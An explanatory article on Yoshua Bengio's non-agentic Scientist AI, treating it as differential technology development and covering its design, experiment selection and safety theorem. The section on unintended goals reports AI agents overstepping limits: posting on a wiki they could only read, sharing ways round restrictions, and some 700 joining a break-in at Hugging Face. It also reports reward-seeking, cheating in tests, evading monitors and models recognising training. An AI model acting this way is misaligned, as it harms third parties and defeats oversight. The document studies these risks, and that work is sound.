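# Non-agentic Scientist AI as differential technology development

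## What are differential technology development and Scientist AI?

Differential technology development is a strategy for making new technology less dangerous by developing technologies that reduce risk before those that increase it. Scientist AI is a design for a powerful AI system that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals in it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, leads the work on it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as an alternative to AI agents, which observe their surroundings and act in them to achieve goals. The two ideas developed in separate literatures, but they are linked by the view that the world would be safer if something like Scientist AI were ready before agents become too capable to control.

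### The order in which technologies arrive

The term goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was pessimistic about bans in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that if a technology is feasible and promises large profits, somebody will probably develop it, because the world has many independent powers and limited means of watching them. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but with nanobots that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach could be terminal. Governments and funders can still influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore recommended holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics while delaying biological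 weapons for as long as possible.

Bostrom counted superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, among the technologies most worth promoting. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that an early superintelligence could help build defences against nanotechnology, whereas early nanotechnology would do little about the dangers of superintelligence. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Michael Nielsen (2024) suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligence as differential technological development. He also doubts Bostrom's reasoning, because the early arrival of superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders.

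Bostrom returned to the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and again in 2019, but the fullest treatment is *Differential technology development* (2022), by Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs, Jacob Swett, Allan Dafoe and Anders Sandberg, most of them then at Oxford. The paper brought the idea into the field of responsible innovation, which had mostly tried to shape one technology at a time. It looks at whole portfolios of technologies and at how one member can lower the risk from another. This idea is narrower than Bostrom's and more useful because, instead of deciding whether a technology is beneficial, one has to say which other technology it makes safer and whether it must arrive first to do so.

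### Risk reducers and substitutes

Their main example is low-emission energy. A technology can reduce the risk from another technology or serve as a safer substitute for it. Carbon capture reduces risk by removing emissions from a coal plant that still burns coal, while solar power supplies the electricity without coal.

Sandberg's chapter *Differential Technology Development*, which builds on the joint paper, further divides the technologies that reduce risk. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. Examples include carbon capture and the permissive action links introduced in the 1960s to reduce the risk of nuclear weapons being misused. Defensive technologies limit the damage without changing the risky technology. Sandberg's example is the seat belt, but a vaccine against an engineered virus is a clearer one because manufacturers build seat belts into the car.

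The distinction matters because the two kinds of technology can fail for different reasons. Carbon capture doesn't reduce a plant's emissions if the owner declines to install it. Solar power can work perfectly and still not reduce emissions if people prefer to keep buying coal, so it has to offer roughly the same benefits at a tolerable price. Sandberg describes how the price of solar modules fell by about 20 per cent with every doubling of the total volume shipped, after years in which the technology was uncompetitive and depended on persistent outside interest. A substitute can therefore start out worse than what it replaces, provided someone keeps funding it.

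### When the approach can work

According to Sandbrink and colleagues, differential technology development requires that people can anticipate a technology's effects, or at least identify them once they appear, and that they can change when technologies arrive relative to one another. The paper finds that both are sometimes possible. The original abstract of *Differential technology development* adds that the approach may still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology. This is relevant to AI agents because companies already sell them.

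People have a poor record of predicting the effects of new technologies. Sandberg recalls that Hiram Maxim expected his machine gun to make war impossible, and that Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his research on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers then used that research for the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology, as with the energy released in a nuclear reaction, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. He thinks it is hardest for general-purpose technologies and those whose effects are mostly indirect. Scientist AI is a difficult case by these criteria, because it is general-purpose by design and much of its expected benefit depends on what people do with its answers.

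Even a device that looks purely protective can be hard to classify. Nielsen's example is the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States. It would stop incoming missiles, but many analysts thought a country safe from retaliation would be more likely to strike first. Nielsen reports that well-informed people often think the answer in such cases is obvious but disagree about what it is. He wants independent evaluators to regularly reassess whether a line of work still deserves the label.

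Speeding up a technology is politically easier than slowing one down. Sandberg points out that restraint needs near-unanimity, because it fails as soon as one developer goes ahead anyway, while a protective technology needs only one willing funder. This favours projects such as Scientist AI, which a single organisation can start without anyone else's agreement. It also means that the delaying half of the strategy tends to be dropped in practice.

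The originators have grown more modest about the idea. In a 2023 revision, Sandbrink and colleagues described it as one way to generate policy options, which would then need wider scrutiny. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), the peer-reviewed version, renamed the idea and kept "differential technological development" only as a keyword. People discussing AI risk still usually use the older term.

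### What makes a system an agent

Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree, and they trace it to three ingredients:

- **Intelligence** is the ability to acquire knowledge and to reason with it.
- **Affordances** are the actions open to a system, and so its power to change the world. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, may be highly intelligent and still have no affordances.
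- **Goal-directedness** is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program has it because it prefers winning to losing.

Goal-directedness is the hardest of these to define, but the paper's examples help. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no preference among the answers, but it gains one if its developers artificially count one class twice as heavily as another. On this account, a language model that has only learned to model human text is not goal-directed either. It usually becomes goal-directed when developers later train it to follow instructions and earn the approval of human raters. A user can also get goal-directed behaviour from the untuned model by writing a goal into the prompt and carrying out whatever the model produces. A system built around a model can therefore be goal-directed even if the model itself is not.

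Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI needs intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances to escape human control in the ways they fear, and that removing any one would prevent most such disasters. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, but its design aims to eliminate goal-directedness and limits affordances to reporting probabilities. The designers restrict two of the three because agency comes in degrees and either restriction might prove incomplete. For example, affordances never quite reach zero, because people read the AI's answers and act on them.

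### A world model and an inference machine

The 2025 design has two parts. The world model takes in observations and generates theories to explain them, written as statements about causes and effects. It keeps many rival theories at once and gives each a probability, which is higher for theories that are simple and fit the data well. The inference machine takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and returns the probability that Y is true given X.

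To do this it averages over the theories. Suppose the question is whether a new drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, and only two theories of how the drug works are in play. The world model gives the first a probability of 0.7, and if it is right the drug has a 90 per cent chance of working. The second has a probability of 0.3 and implies a 20 per cent chance. The answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. In general, with D for the data and T for a theory,

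P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | X, D) × P(Y | X, T),

where the sum runs over all theories. No computer can carry out that sum for every theory of the world, so a neural network learns to approximate it, and Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power.

Scientist AI would also separate what people write from what is true. A language model learns which words tend to follow which, so it can learn to repeat the falsehoods people write. Scientist AI would treat "someone wrote that the drug works" as an observation and "the drug works" as one hidden cause that might explain it, alongside others such as the writer's wish to sell the drug. It would also carry no memory from one query to the next, so the same question in the same context would always get the same answer. The designers want to leave out memory because an agent needs some lasting record of its goals to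 pursue them.

LawZero is a nonprofit that launched in June 2025 to develop new technical approaches to AI safety, based on research that Bengio leads (Fortune, 2026). Its research programme centres on Scientist AI.

### Three uses and the role of each

Others describe the proposal by Bengio and his co-authors as differential technology development, but Bengio and his co-authors do not present it that way. They speak of a "safer path" and appeal to the precautionary principle, the rule that one should hold off from actions that might do extreme harm until one understands the risk. LawZero's account of its research doesn't use the term either. The label fits each of the three uses they foresee for Scientist AI in a different way.

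As a **research tool**, Scientist AI would help human scientists by proposing theories and informative experiments, which people would then carry out. It would replace agents that laboratories might otherwise build for the same work. Bengio and colleagues hope that if society can get many of the benefits of AI safely, countries will find it easier to agree on rules against the most dangerous kinds. This is the closest the proposal comes to the part of the strategy that involves delaying dangerous technologies. The research tool would also help produce other protective technologies, such as new medicines, though Bengio and colleagues warn in the same paper that a user could ask it for help with a biological weapon.

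As a **guardrail**, Scientist AI would check an agent's proposed actions before the agent takes them. It would consider the plausible readings of a safety rule, estimate the probability that an action breaks at least one of them, and block the action if that probability is above a set threshold. In Sandberg's terms, this is a defensive technology because it leaves the agent unchanged. It becomes a safety technology if developers also use it to suggest changes during an agent's training, as the paper also proposes. Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so it has to keep pace with agents as people improve them. They plan to build a first version soon by adapting existing language models, and to train the full system from scratch later.

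Using Scientist AI as a guardrail somewhat undermines its use as a research tool. A good guardrail would make agents easier to deploy and weaken the case for switching to something else, just as carbon capture gives the owner of a coal plant a reason to keep it open. The paper accepts the guardrail as a hedge because companies may build powerful agents whatever anyone advises.

The last use is as an **aid to designing safer advanced AI**. Scientist AI would help researchers find out whether anyone can build a reliably safe superintelligent agent and, if so, how. It would then be a source of other protective technologies, in the form of methods for making AI safe. Bengio and colleagues think it would be reckless to give this job to an agent that nobody can yet trust, since it might hide back doors in the code it proposes. They also argue that humanity may need a superintelligent agent as a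 defence against a rogue system that somebody else has built. That brings the proposal close to Bostrom's 2002 position, with the large difference that the trustworthy non-agent comes first and the superintelligent agent follows only if the research shows how to make it safe.

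## How could a system that only predicts do scientific research?

Scientist AI would estimate which theories the evidence supports and which experiment would best tell them apart, and people would run the experiments. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system would form its estimates. It replaces the 2025 design's world model and inference machine with a Predictor, which gives the probabilities, and an Explainer, which suggests reasons for the Predictor to consider. The paper gives little detail on choosing experiments, so the method for that still comes from the 2025 paper.

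### Separating claims from facts

The first step, which they call epistemic contextualisation, turns the training text into statements that are true. People write many things that are false, and a greeting such as "Hello!" is neither true nor false. It is still true that a particular person wrote those words in a particular place at a particular time. The rewritten dataset therefore contains two kinds of record:

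- A **factual observation** gives a direct measurement, the output of a computer program or a proven statement.
- A **communication act** states that a named source said something, and gives the venue and date.

Any doubtful claim enters the dataset as a communication act. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a conference talk (Bengio, 2025), treats even the claims in scientific papers this way. The 2026 paper gives the example of the Flat Earth Society, whose FAQ states that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards at 9.8 metres per second squared. The dataset would record only that the society made this claim in 2025. The claim itself would become a hypothesis, which would likely receive a tiny probability because it conflicts with so much other evidence.

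Outside mathematics and the sciences, almost all the records would be communication acts. The system might become good at predicting what people write without learning whether any of it is true. To prevent this, the new design requires the system to use the 2025 idea of treating a claim's truth as a hidden cause, or latent variable. Whenever a source claims X, the system must assign a probability to "X is true", even though nobody has labelled X as true or false.

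Bengio and colleagues expect the system to explain most of its data with facts, because a single fact can account for many records. If a compound lowers blood pressure, for example, that fact helps explain trial reports, doctors' notes and patients' accounts in several languages, which would otherwise each need their own explanation. However, a popular myth also appears in many places, so the system would have to work out when sources had copied one another.

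Research on ordinary language models suggests that a network can learn a hidden truth variable, but may not do so reliably. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes an artificial dataset in which false claims tend to appear next to other false claims. A model can predict the second claim better if it first infers whether the text is truthful. Models trained on this data came to separate true and false statements internally, in the same way researchers find in large language models.

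*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gives less encouraging results. The researchers showed models claims that were obviously true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", and then tested them on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that had learned only what sounds true would do badly. During training, the models switched back and forth between following what is true and following what sounds true, instead of improving steadily. This suggests that more training alone will not give "X is true" the right meaning, but it does not refute contextualisation, because the models had learned from ordinary text.

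When an audience member at his talk asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, Bengio named the risk that the meaning of the latent statements would drift. The 2026 paper suggests testing for drift by checking whether the Predictor gives consistent answers when people paraphrase a statement, translate it or contradict it.

### What the Predictor learns

The Predictor answers a question with a probability, and its developers want that probability to match the Bayesian posterior. This is the probability one reaches by starting with an initial belief, called the prior, and revising it in the light of evidence. For a theory T and data D, Bayes' rule is

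P(T | D) = P(T) × P(D | T) / P(D).

P(T) is the prior, and P(D | T) is how probable the data would be if the theory were right. P(D) is the average of P(D | T) across all the theories, weighted by their priors. A theory therefore becomes more probable if it predicted the data better than the other theories did on average.

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides, and it lands heads. The probability of that result is 0.5 for a fair coin and 1 for a two-headed coin, or 0.75 on average. The probability that the coin has two heads therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 1 / 0.75, or about 0.67. If the coin landed heads again, the probability would rise to 0.8.

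The right source for a prior over scientific theories is less obvious. The 2025 design favours simple theories, and Bengio and colleagues measure simplicity by how short a theory is when written in a chosen language. Each extra binary digit halves the prior. A theory that takes ten more digits to write than its rival therefore starts out 1,024 times less probable, and the two become equally probable only if the data are 1,024 times more likely under the longer theory. They leave the choice of language open, although it affects which theories count as short.

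Once developers fix the prior and the data, every well-posed question has exactly one correct answer. The training objective measures how far the Predictor is from those answers, not what effects its answers have after deployment. An answer that is correct in this sense can still be wrong about the world if the data are poor or the prior is bad. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest, meaning that it reports what the evidence supports without trying to influence anyone.

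The 2025 plan was to train the neural network that approximates the posterior largely on artificial examples generated from the system's own theories. Bengio and colleagues compare this with the board game Go. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. AlphaGo became better than any human by learning from games generated from those rules. Similarly, a compact theory of physics could generate as many practice questions as the available computing power allows. But unlike AlphaGo, which was given the rules, Scientist AI would have to discover the rules of the world. Bengio and colleagues concede that this approach has generally been less successful when the system has to learn the rules first.

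Limited computing power also affects which theories the system would rely on. The equations of quantum physics apply to all molecules, but using them to predict how a large molecule behaves takes too much calculation. The system would favour the approximations of chemistry, or those of biology for still larger structures, because they would give better predictions with the available computing power.

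### What the Explainer adds

A neural network can answer immediately, but its quick answers are sometimes incoherent, especially when the question is unfamiliar. For harder questions, a second trained model, the Explainer, proposes a small set of statements that might bear on the answer. The Predictor estimates how probable those statements are and what they imply. The system repeats this with several sets of statements and averages the results.

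Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mathematical conjecture, where a good sketch of a proof can justify more confidence than an immediate guess. The Explainer would write the sketch, and the Predictor would estimate how likely each step is to be right. If the sketch has three steps, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being right given the steps before it, the whole sketch has a 0.9³, or about 73 per cent, chance of being right.

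This resembles chain of thought, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. But each line of the Explainer's reasoning is a statement that is either true or false, and the Predictor gives it a probability. If an argument reads well but doesn't support its conclusion, the probabilities should be inconsistent with each other. People can also read the statements along with the answer.

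The design cannot guarantee that the system will find good new theories. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to looking for mountains with very poor sight and only an altimeter. The searcher can measure the height of any spot they visit and guess from the terrain where else to look, but an undiscovered peak may always be higher. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system every existing scientific theory as a hypothesis, so that it at least considers everything people have already thought of, though a research tool would also need to come up with new theories.

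### Choosing an experiment

The 2025 paper describes research as a cycle. The system starts with data, forms competing theories to explain them and gives each theory a probability. It proposes experiments that could distinguish between the theories. People carry out or simulate one of these experiments and add the result to the data. The system updates the probabilities, and the cycle begins again.

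To compare experiments, the system would estimate their information gain, which is how much the result should reduce uncertainty about the theories on average. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. If one theory has probability p and its only rival has probability 1 − p, the uncertainty in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This equals 1 when p is 0.5, and falls towards 0 as one theory becomes certain.

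Suppose a strain of bacteria survives an antibiotic, and there are two theories about how. Either the bacteria pump the drug out of their cells or they make an enzyme that breaks it down. Each theory has a probability of 0.5. In Experiment A, researchers add a chemical that blocks the pump, and the result is positive if the antibiotic now works. In Experiment B, they check whether the strain grows unusually slowly, as it might if pumping uses energy.

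| | Experiment A | Experiment B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a positive result if the pump theory is right | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Chance of a positive result if the enzyme theory is right | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Probability of the pump theory after a positive result | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Probability of the pump theory after a negative result | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Expected information gain | 0.53 bits | 0.03 bits |

The overall chance of a positive result in Experiment A is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. By Bayes' rule, a positive result raises the probability of the pump theory to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.9 and lowers that of the enzyme theory to 0.1. A negative result does the reverse. Either way, the uncertainty falls from 1 bit to H(0.9), or about 0.47 bits, so the gain is about 0.53 bits. Experiment B leaves the probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4. The uncertainty is then about 0.97 bits, so the gain is only about 0.03 bits.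 Researchers would need six positive results in a row from Experiment B to be at least as confident in the pump theory as after one positive result from Experiment A.

The gain also depends on what researchers already know. After a positive result from Experiment A, repeating it would have a gain of only about 0.21 bits, and a different experiment might be better. An experiment that would succeed nine times out of ten under both theories has a gain of zero.

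Information gain does not measure an experiment's cost, its danger or whether its question matters. Bengio and colleagues would use Scientist AI as a guardrail to screen out dangerous or unethical experiments, and have people carry out the rest. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) foresees a similar division of labour even for research with AI agents, in which scientists choose the experiments and the AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. Zitnik points out that biomedical tests are slow, costly and only partly informative, so choosing them well is especially valuable.

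### Training a network to propose experiments

With two experiments, one can calculate both gains. A real laboratory could run far more experiments than anyone could list, so the 2025 plan is to train a neural network called a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, to propose promising ones. A GFlowNet learns to produce each candidate with a probability proportional to its score. It might build a proposal one choice at a time, picking an organism, then a compound, then a dose.

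If Experiments A and B were the only options, a GFlowNet scored on information gain would propose A about 95 per cent of the time and B about 5 per cent, while a system trained to maximise the score would always propose A. Sometimes proposing B is useful because the scores are estimates, and because people may prefer an experiment that is cheaper or easier to run.

Calculating the exact gain of every proposal would be too slow, since it means averaging over many theories and many possible results. A separate network would therefore learn to estimate the gain from imaginary experiments. To produce each training example, the system would:

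1. pick a candidate experiment;
2. draw a relevant theory at random, according to the theories' current probabilities;
3. draw a result at random, according to what that theory predicts.

It would then divide the probability of the result under that theory by the overall probability of the result and take the logarithm. For a positive result in Experiment A under the pump theory, this is log₂(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.85. For a negative result, it is log₂(0.1 / 0.5), or about −2.32. Positive results come up nine times out of ten under the pump theory, so the average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, which is again about 0.53 bits. The enzyme theory gives the same average. After many such examples, the network can estimate the gain of a new experiment directly, and the GFlowNet can use that estimate as its score.

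All of this happens inside the computer, so it costs little money, but the estimates can be no better than the theories behind them. If the bacteria survive for some third reason, Experiment A may still score 0.53 bits for distinguishing between two wrong theories.

### How much of the system exists

The 2026 paper describes what contextualisation must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. It defines the Predictor's training objective mainly by the requirement that only the Bayesian posterior gets a perfect score. Bengio and colleagues leave to future work how to approximate the posterior efficiently, and how to test whether contextualisation succeeds and whether factual statements keep their intended meaning.

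Researchers have already used GFlowNets to generate causal theories, sampling them approximately in proportion to their posterior probabilities. But according to the 2025 paper, they had done this only for short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems.

LawZero's research page lists one experiment, which does not test contextualisation, the Predictor or the Explainer. Damiano Fornasiere, Mirko Bronzi and colleagues examined whether ordinary language models can detect interference with their own activations, the internal numbers a network computes as it processes text. The researchers chose a sentence and either blanked out some of the activations there, as in a training technique called dropout, or added random noise. They then asked the model multiple-choice questions about which sentence they had disturbed or how they had disturbed it.

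The models came from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families and had 8 to 32 billion parameters. All of them could easily detect and locate the disturbance, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples in the prompt to tell dropout from noise. One model, Qwen3-32B, got better at naming the type of disturbance without any examples as the disturbance got stronger. Because developers use dropout in training, the researchers discuss whether a model could use such signals to recognise that it is in training. That matters for the safety of ordinary models, but it is not evidence that a Predictor would work.

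Bengio and colleagues suggest a partial test that would not require the whole system. Researchers could train an existing language model further on contextualised data and see whether it becomes safer and more accurate. The finished Predictor, however, is not supposed to start from such a model, which would already have learned to imitate people.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the new design, likewise mentions proposed experiments but reports no results. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components at scale. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* said researchers were still building the system.

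### When choosing experiments becomes a goal

The Predictor is meant to have no preference among outcomes, but the experiment generator arguably has one, because it favours experiments that reduce uncertainty. A capable system with that aim could find bad ways to achieve it, such as proposing a procedure that corrupts the laboratory's records so that one theory appears certain.

Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a system designing experiments might try to tamper with its sources of information. They propose ruling out such tampering when defining which experiments count, and having the system reason about an imagined world that does not contain its own computations. Its predictions would then not include plans to alter its own code.

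The later work puts more emphasis on who or what makes the choices. In his talk, Bengio compares the system to a theoretical scientist who tries to understand the data but doesn't plan experiments, though people could use its predictions to plan them. Under the 2026 design, any agency belongs to people or to the scaffold, the ordinary, inspectable code around the Predictor. If a learned component chooses which databases to search or which simulations to run, its developers should judge it only by whether the Predictor's answers become more accurate. Bengio accepts that a scaffold could still turn the Predictor into an agent, just as a user can with a language model, but he argues that developers would at least know they were doing this.

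A program could propose an experiment, have a robotic laboratory run it, and use the result to propose the next one. Such a program would observe its surroundings and act in them to reduce uncertainty, so it would be an agent even if the Predictor inside it were not. The 2025 paper describes feeding outputs and new observations back into the next query as a way to convert Scientist AI into an agent. The proposed research cycle differs from this program mainly in that a person decides which experiment to run. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a system built around the Predictor may be agentic, and their safety argument does not cover the design of such systems.

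The generator's goal is at least narrow. The 2025 method scores each experiment by what that experiment alone would reveal, so it doesn't reward the generator for planning a long series of experiments. This limits the generator's usefulness, because scientists often do work that teaches them little at first but makes a decisive experiment possible later. In the antibiotic example, they might spend months breeding bacteria that lack the pump. People would have to plan such work themselves, or developers would have to let the system plan further ahead. But Bengio and colleagues warn that asking Scientist AI for plans of action could bring back the risks they associate with agents.

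## Why is it thought safer than an agent, and how far does the argument reach?

Scientist AI can safely replace AI agents only if it lacks what makes agents dangerous. Its designers think the danger comes from agents pursuing goals that nobody chose. They argue that today's training methods produce such goals and that their own methods would almost never do so.

### How training creates unintended goals

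Both stages of a modern AI model's training can give it unintended goals, according to Bengio's September 2026 blog post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* In the first stage, the model learns to imitate text written by people who had their own goals. The second stage, reinforcement learning, adjusts the network to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers reward a model for solving problems with checkable answers, completing tasks with software tools, and giving responses that human raters like.

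Human approval is a vague target, and a system can earn it by flattery as well as by honesty. Training can also favour self-preservation without rewarding it directly, because a system that keeps running and controls its surroundings is better placed to achieve almost any goal. Imitating human writing may strengthen this tendency, since survival is a constant theme in it. Bengio uses "seeks" without making any claim about consciousness, to mean that a system behaves as if it were pursuing rewards, even after training has ended and the rewards have stopped.

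His main examples are that year's incidents with AI agents. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes one from mid-June, in which OpenAI's agents had to look things up on the web. They were allowed to read pages but not to write on them, yet they found a way to post on an obscure German wiki. Researchers later counted 18,000 posts, in which the agents asked one another for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions.

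A more serious incident followed in July, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test would score them. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) points out that together they could pursue goals that none could have achieved alone. Bengio thinks such cooperation follows from training on rewards, since agents with overlapping goals all gain by sharing information. He expects it to get worse under current methods, because larger models with more training are better at finding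 whatever earns a reward.

This has some experimental support. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it pursues what it believes its grader rewards rather than what its designers intended. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions followed the grader more often.

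In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026), Baum and his co-authors, including Bengio, explain the Hugging Face attack through the agents' incentives. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for finishing a task and loses 10 if a monitor catches it breaking a rule. If it obeys the rules, it finishes 30 per cent of the time and earns 3 points on average. If it breaks them, it finishes 90 per cent of the time and is caught 20 per cent of the time, so it averages 9 − 2 = 7 points. Training will then favour breaking the rules. A monitor that caught 70 per cent of violations would cut that average to 2 points, less than the agent earns by obeying, but more training could also make the agent better at evading the monitor. Baum and his co-authors conclude that more training can make such a system less safe.

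In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), five models cheated in 88 per cent of the relevant test episodes, but adding one sentence that stated the priority cut cheating to 0 of 280 episodes. Some cheating may therefore come from ambiguous instructions, which companies can fix without giving up agents. But clearer instructions may not be enough. According to Baum and his co-authors, an agent that can tell safety training from task training may learn to respect rules only in safety training. The Hugging Face agents also acted against safety instructions that the model appeared to understand.

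The diagnosis is plausible for rewards and less certain for imitation, since every system involved had been trained with both. The incidents also do not show that a model trained in some third way would behave better, so that part of the case rests on theory.

### Training that ignores consequences

The theory centres on consequence invariance, which means that training never favours a Predictor for the effects its answers would have on the world. If two versions of the Predictor fit the data equally well, training must score them equally, even if one version's answers would persuade people to buy it more computers.

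The Predictor can still learn about consequences. Its developers may train it to estimate how likely a bank is to fail if interest rates rise, or what would happen if it gave a particular answer. They may penalize an estimate for departing from the evidence, but not because giving that answer would have bad consequences.

To secure this property, developers would add nothing to the dataset once a training run begins. Otherwise the system could improve its score by making the world easier to predict. For instance, a traffic forecaster trained on the results of its own forecasts might do best by sending every driver down the same road. People can add any effects they observe from the Predictor's answers to the dataset for the next run. In his 2025 talk, Bengio also ruled out training on imagined feedback, in which the system works out how a biased answer would reduce its future errors and learns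 to give that answer.

These rules would forbid some ordinary business practices. Companies often release two versions of a product and keep the one that users prefer. Choosing between Predictors this way would bring back the reward for pleasing people, and Bengio and colleagues explicitly prohibit choosing a version based on its results after deployment.

The mathematical definition of consequence invariance uses two futures that the prior treats as equally likely, such as a coin landing heads or tails tomorrow. A training objective is consequence-invariant if swapping these futures throughout the system's questions and answers leaves its score unchanged. An objective that rewarded a Predictor for making heads more likely would fail this test.

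In Bengio and colleagues' main example, a counter starts at zero and moves up or down one step at a time, and each published prediction influences the next step. A Predictor steering the counter to +10 would have to push it up from below 10 and down from above. Consequence invariance rules this out, because any pull towards +10 must come with an equal pull towards −10. But it doesn't stop a Predictor from holding the counter at zero, because that behaviour stays the same when up and down are swapped. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues have not analysed. They also acknowledge that consequence invariance would be difficult to verify by testing a finished system from the outside.

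### The safety theorem

In his talk, Bengio compared the ideal Predictor to the laws of physics, which have no preference for one state of the world over another. Real training would only approximate that ideal, and the result would depend partly on chance, because a network starts with random numbers. The safety theorem limits the probability that a dangerous Predictor arises during training.

The designers define "dangerous" in terms of a chosen harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. The guardrail withholds any answer that the Predictor estimates would raise the odds of that event by at least a set amount. A Predictor is dangerous if, despite this check, its answers would together raise the odds of the event beyond an acceptable limit, compared with a system that never answered.

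Bengio and colleagues then sort all possible Predictors into bands by their loss, the score that measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the correct probabilities. They do this because accurate Predictors are rare among random networks. A network that answers every question with 0.5 is harmless but useless, so a low share of dangerous Predictors among random networks would reveal little about the accurate ones. The theorem uses two quantities:

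- **R_shell** is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training begins.
- **C_bad** is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share within any band, at any step.

The theorem states that

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Before training, the dangerous share of each band is at most R_shell. Training multiplies that share by at most C_bad, so afterwards it is at most C_bad × R_shell in every band. The overall probability is an average across the bands, so it is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

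Suppose that at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and that training makes dangerous ones up to a thousand times more common. The probability that training produces a dangerous one is then at most one in a million. If training could make them a billion times more common, the limit would be 1, which is true of any probability. These numbers are invented, because nobody can yet calculate either quantity.

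### Why the numbers might be small

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users, the Predictor might have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of them. If each error had a 1 per cent chance and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

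But errors in a neural network are often not independent. A single flaw that made the Predictor underestimate the harm of flattery could lead it to wrongly approve all 10,000 replies. If 1 per cent of the Predictors in a band had that flaw, R_shell would be at least 1 per cent. Bengio and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't assume independence, and that the figure only illustrates the scale. They also accept that their more detailed estimate could fail if the harmful errors lie in directions where a network can change a lot with little effect on its loss.

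Bengio made a similar point with the game of Go in his talk. If only one move in a hundred is good and a game takes about 100 good moves, a player who moves at random has about a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of playing a winning game. Yet AlphaGo won consistently, because its training rewarded winning. In the theorem's terms, a tiny R_shell does not protect against an enormous C_bad. Consequence invariance is the reason to expect a small C_bad, because training would have no signal towards dangerous Predictors and could favour them only by accident.

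Testing could show that the numbers are too high but could hardly show that they are low enough. If researchers examined 1,000 Predictors from a band and found none dangerous, they could be 95 per cent confident only that the dangerous share of the band was below about 0.3 per cent. To show in the same way that the share was below one in a billion, they would have to examine about three billion Predictors. Bengio and colleagues accept that showing the numbers are low enough would need a better theoretical argument or new sampling methods.

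The parts of the safety case therefore have very different support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant | Proof |
| The probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proof, given a finite C_bad and no training into bands that random networks never occupy |
| R_shell is very small | Informal argument from the need for coordinated errors |
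| C_bad is small | Informal argument from consequence invariance |
| Training brings the Predictor close to the posterior, and statements keep their intended meaning | Assumption, with informal arguments |
| The guardrail would keep total harm within the limit even with a perfect Predictor | Assumption that developers must check for each use |

The last assumption is easy to overlook. If each answer raised the odds of harm by 1 per cent and the effects compounded, 1,000 individually acceptable answers would multiply the odds by about 21,000. Developers would need to limit the total risk as well as the risk of each answer.

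Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. The result still depends on the accuracy and guardrail assumptions, and it gives no guarantee for a system whose training stops early.

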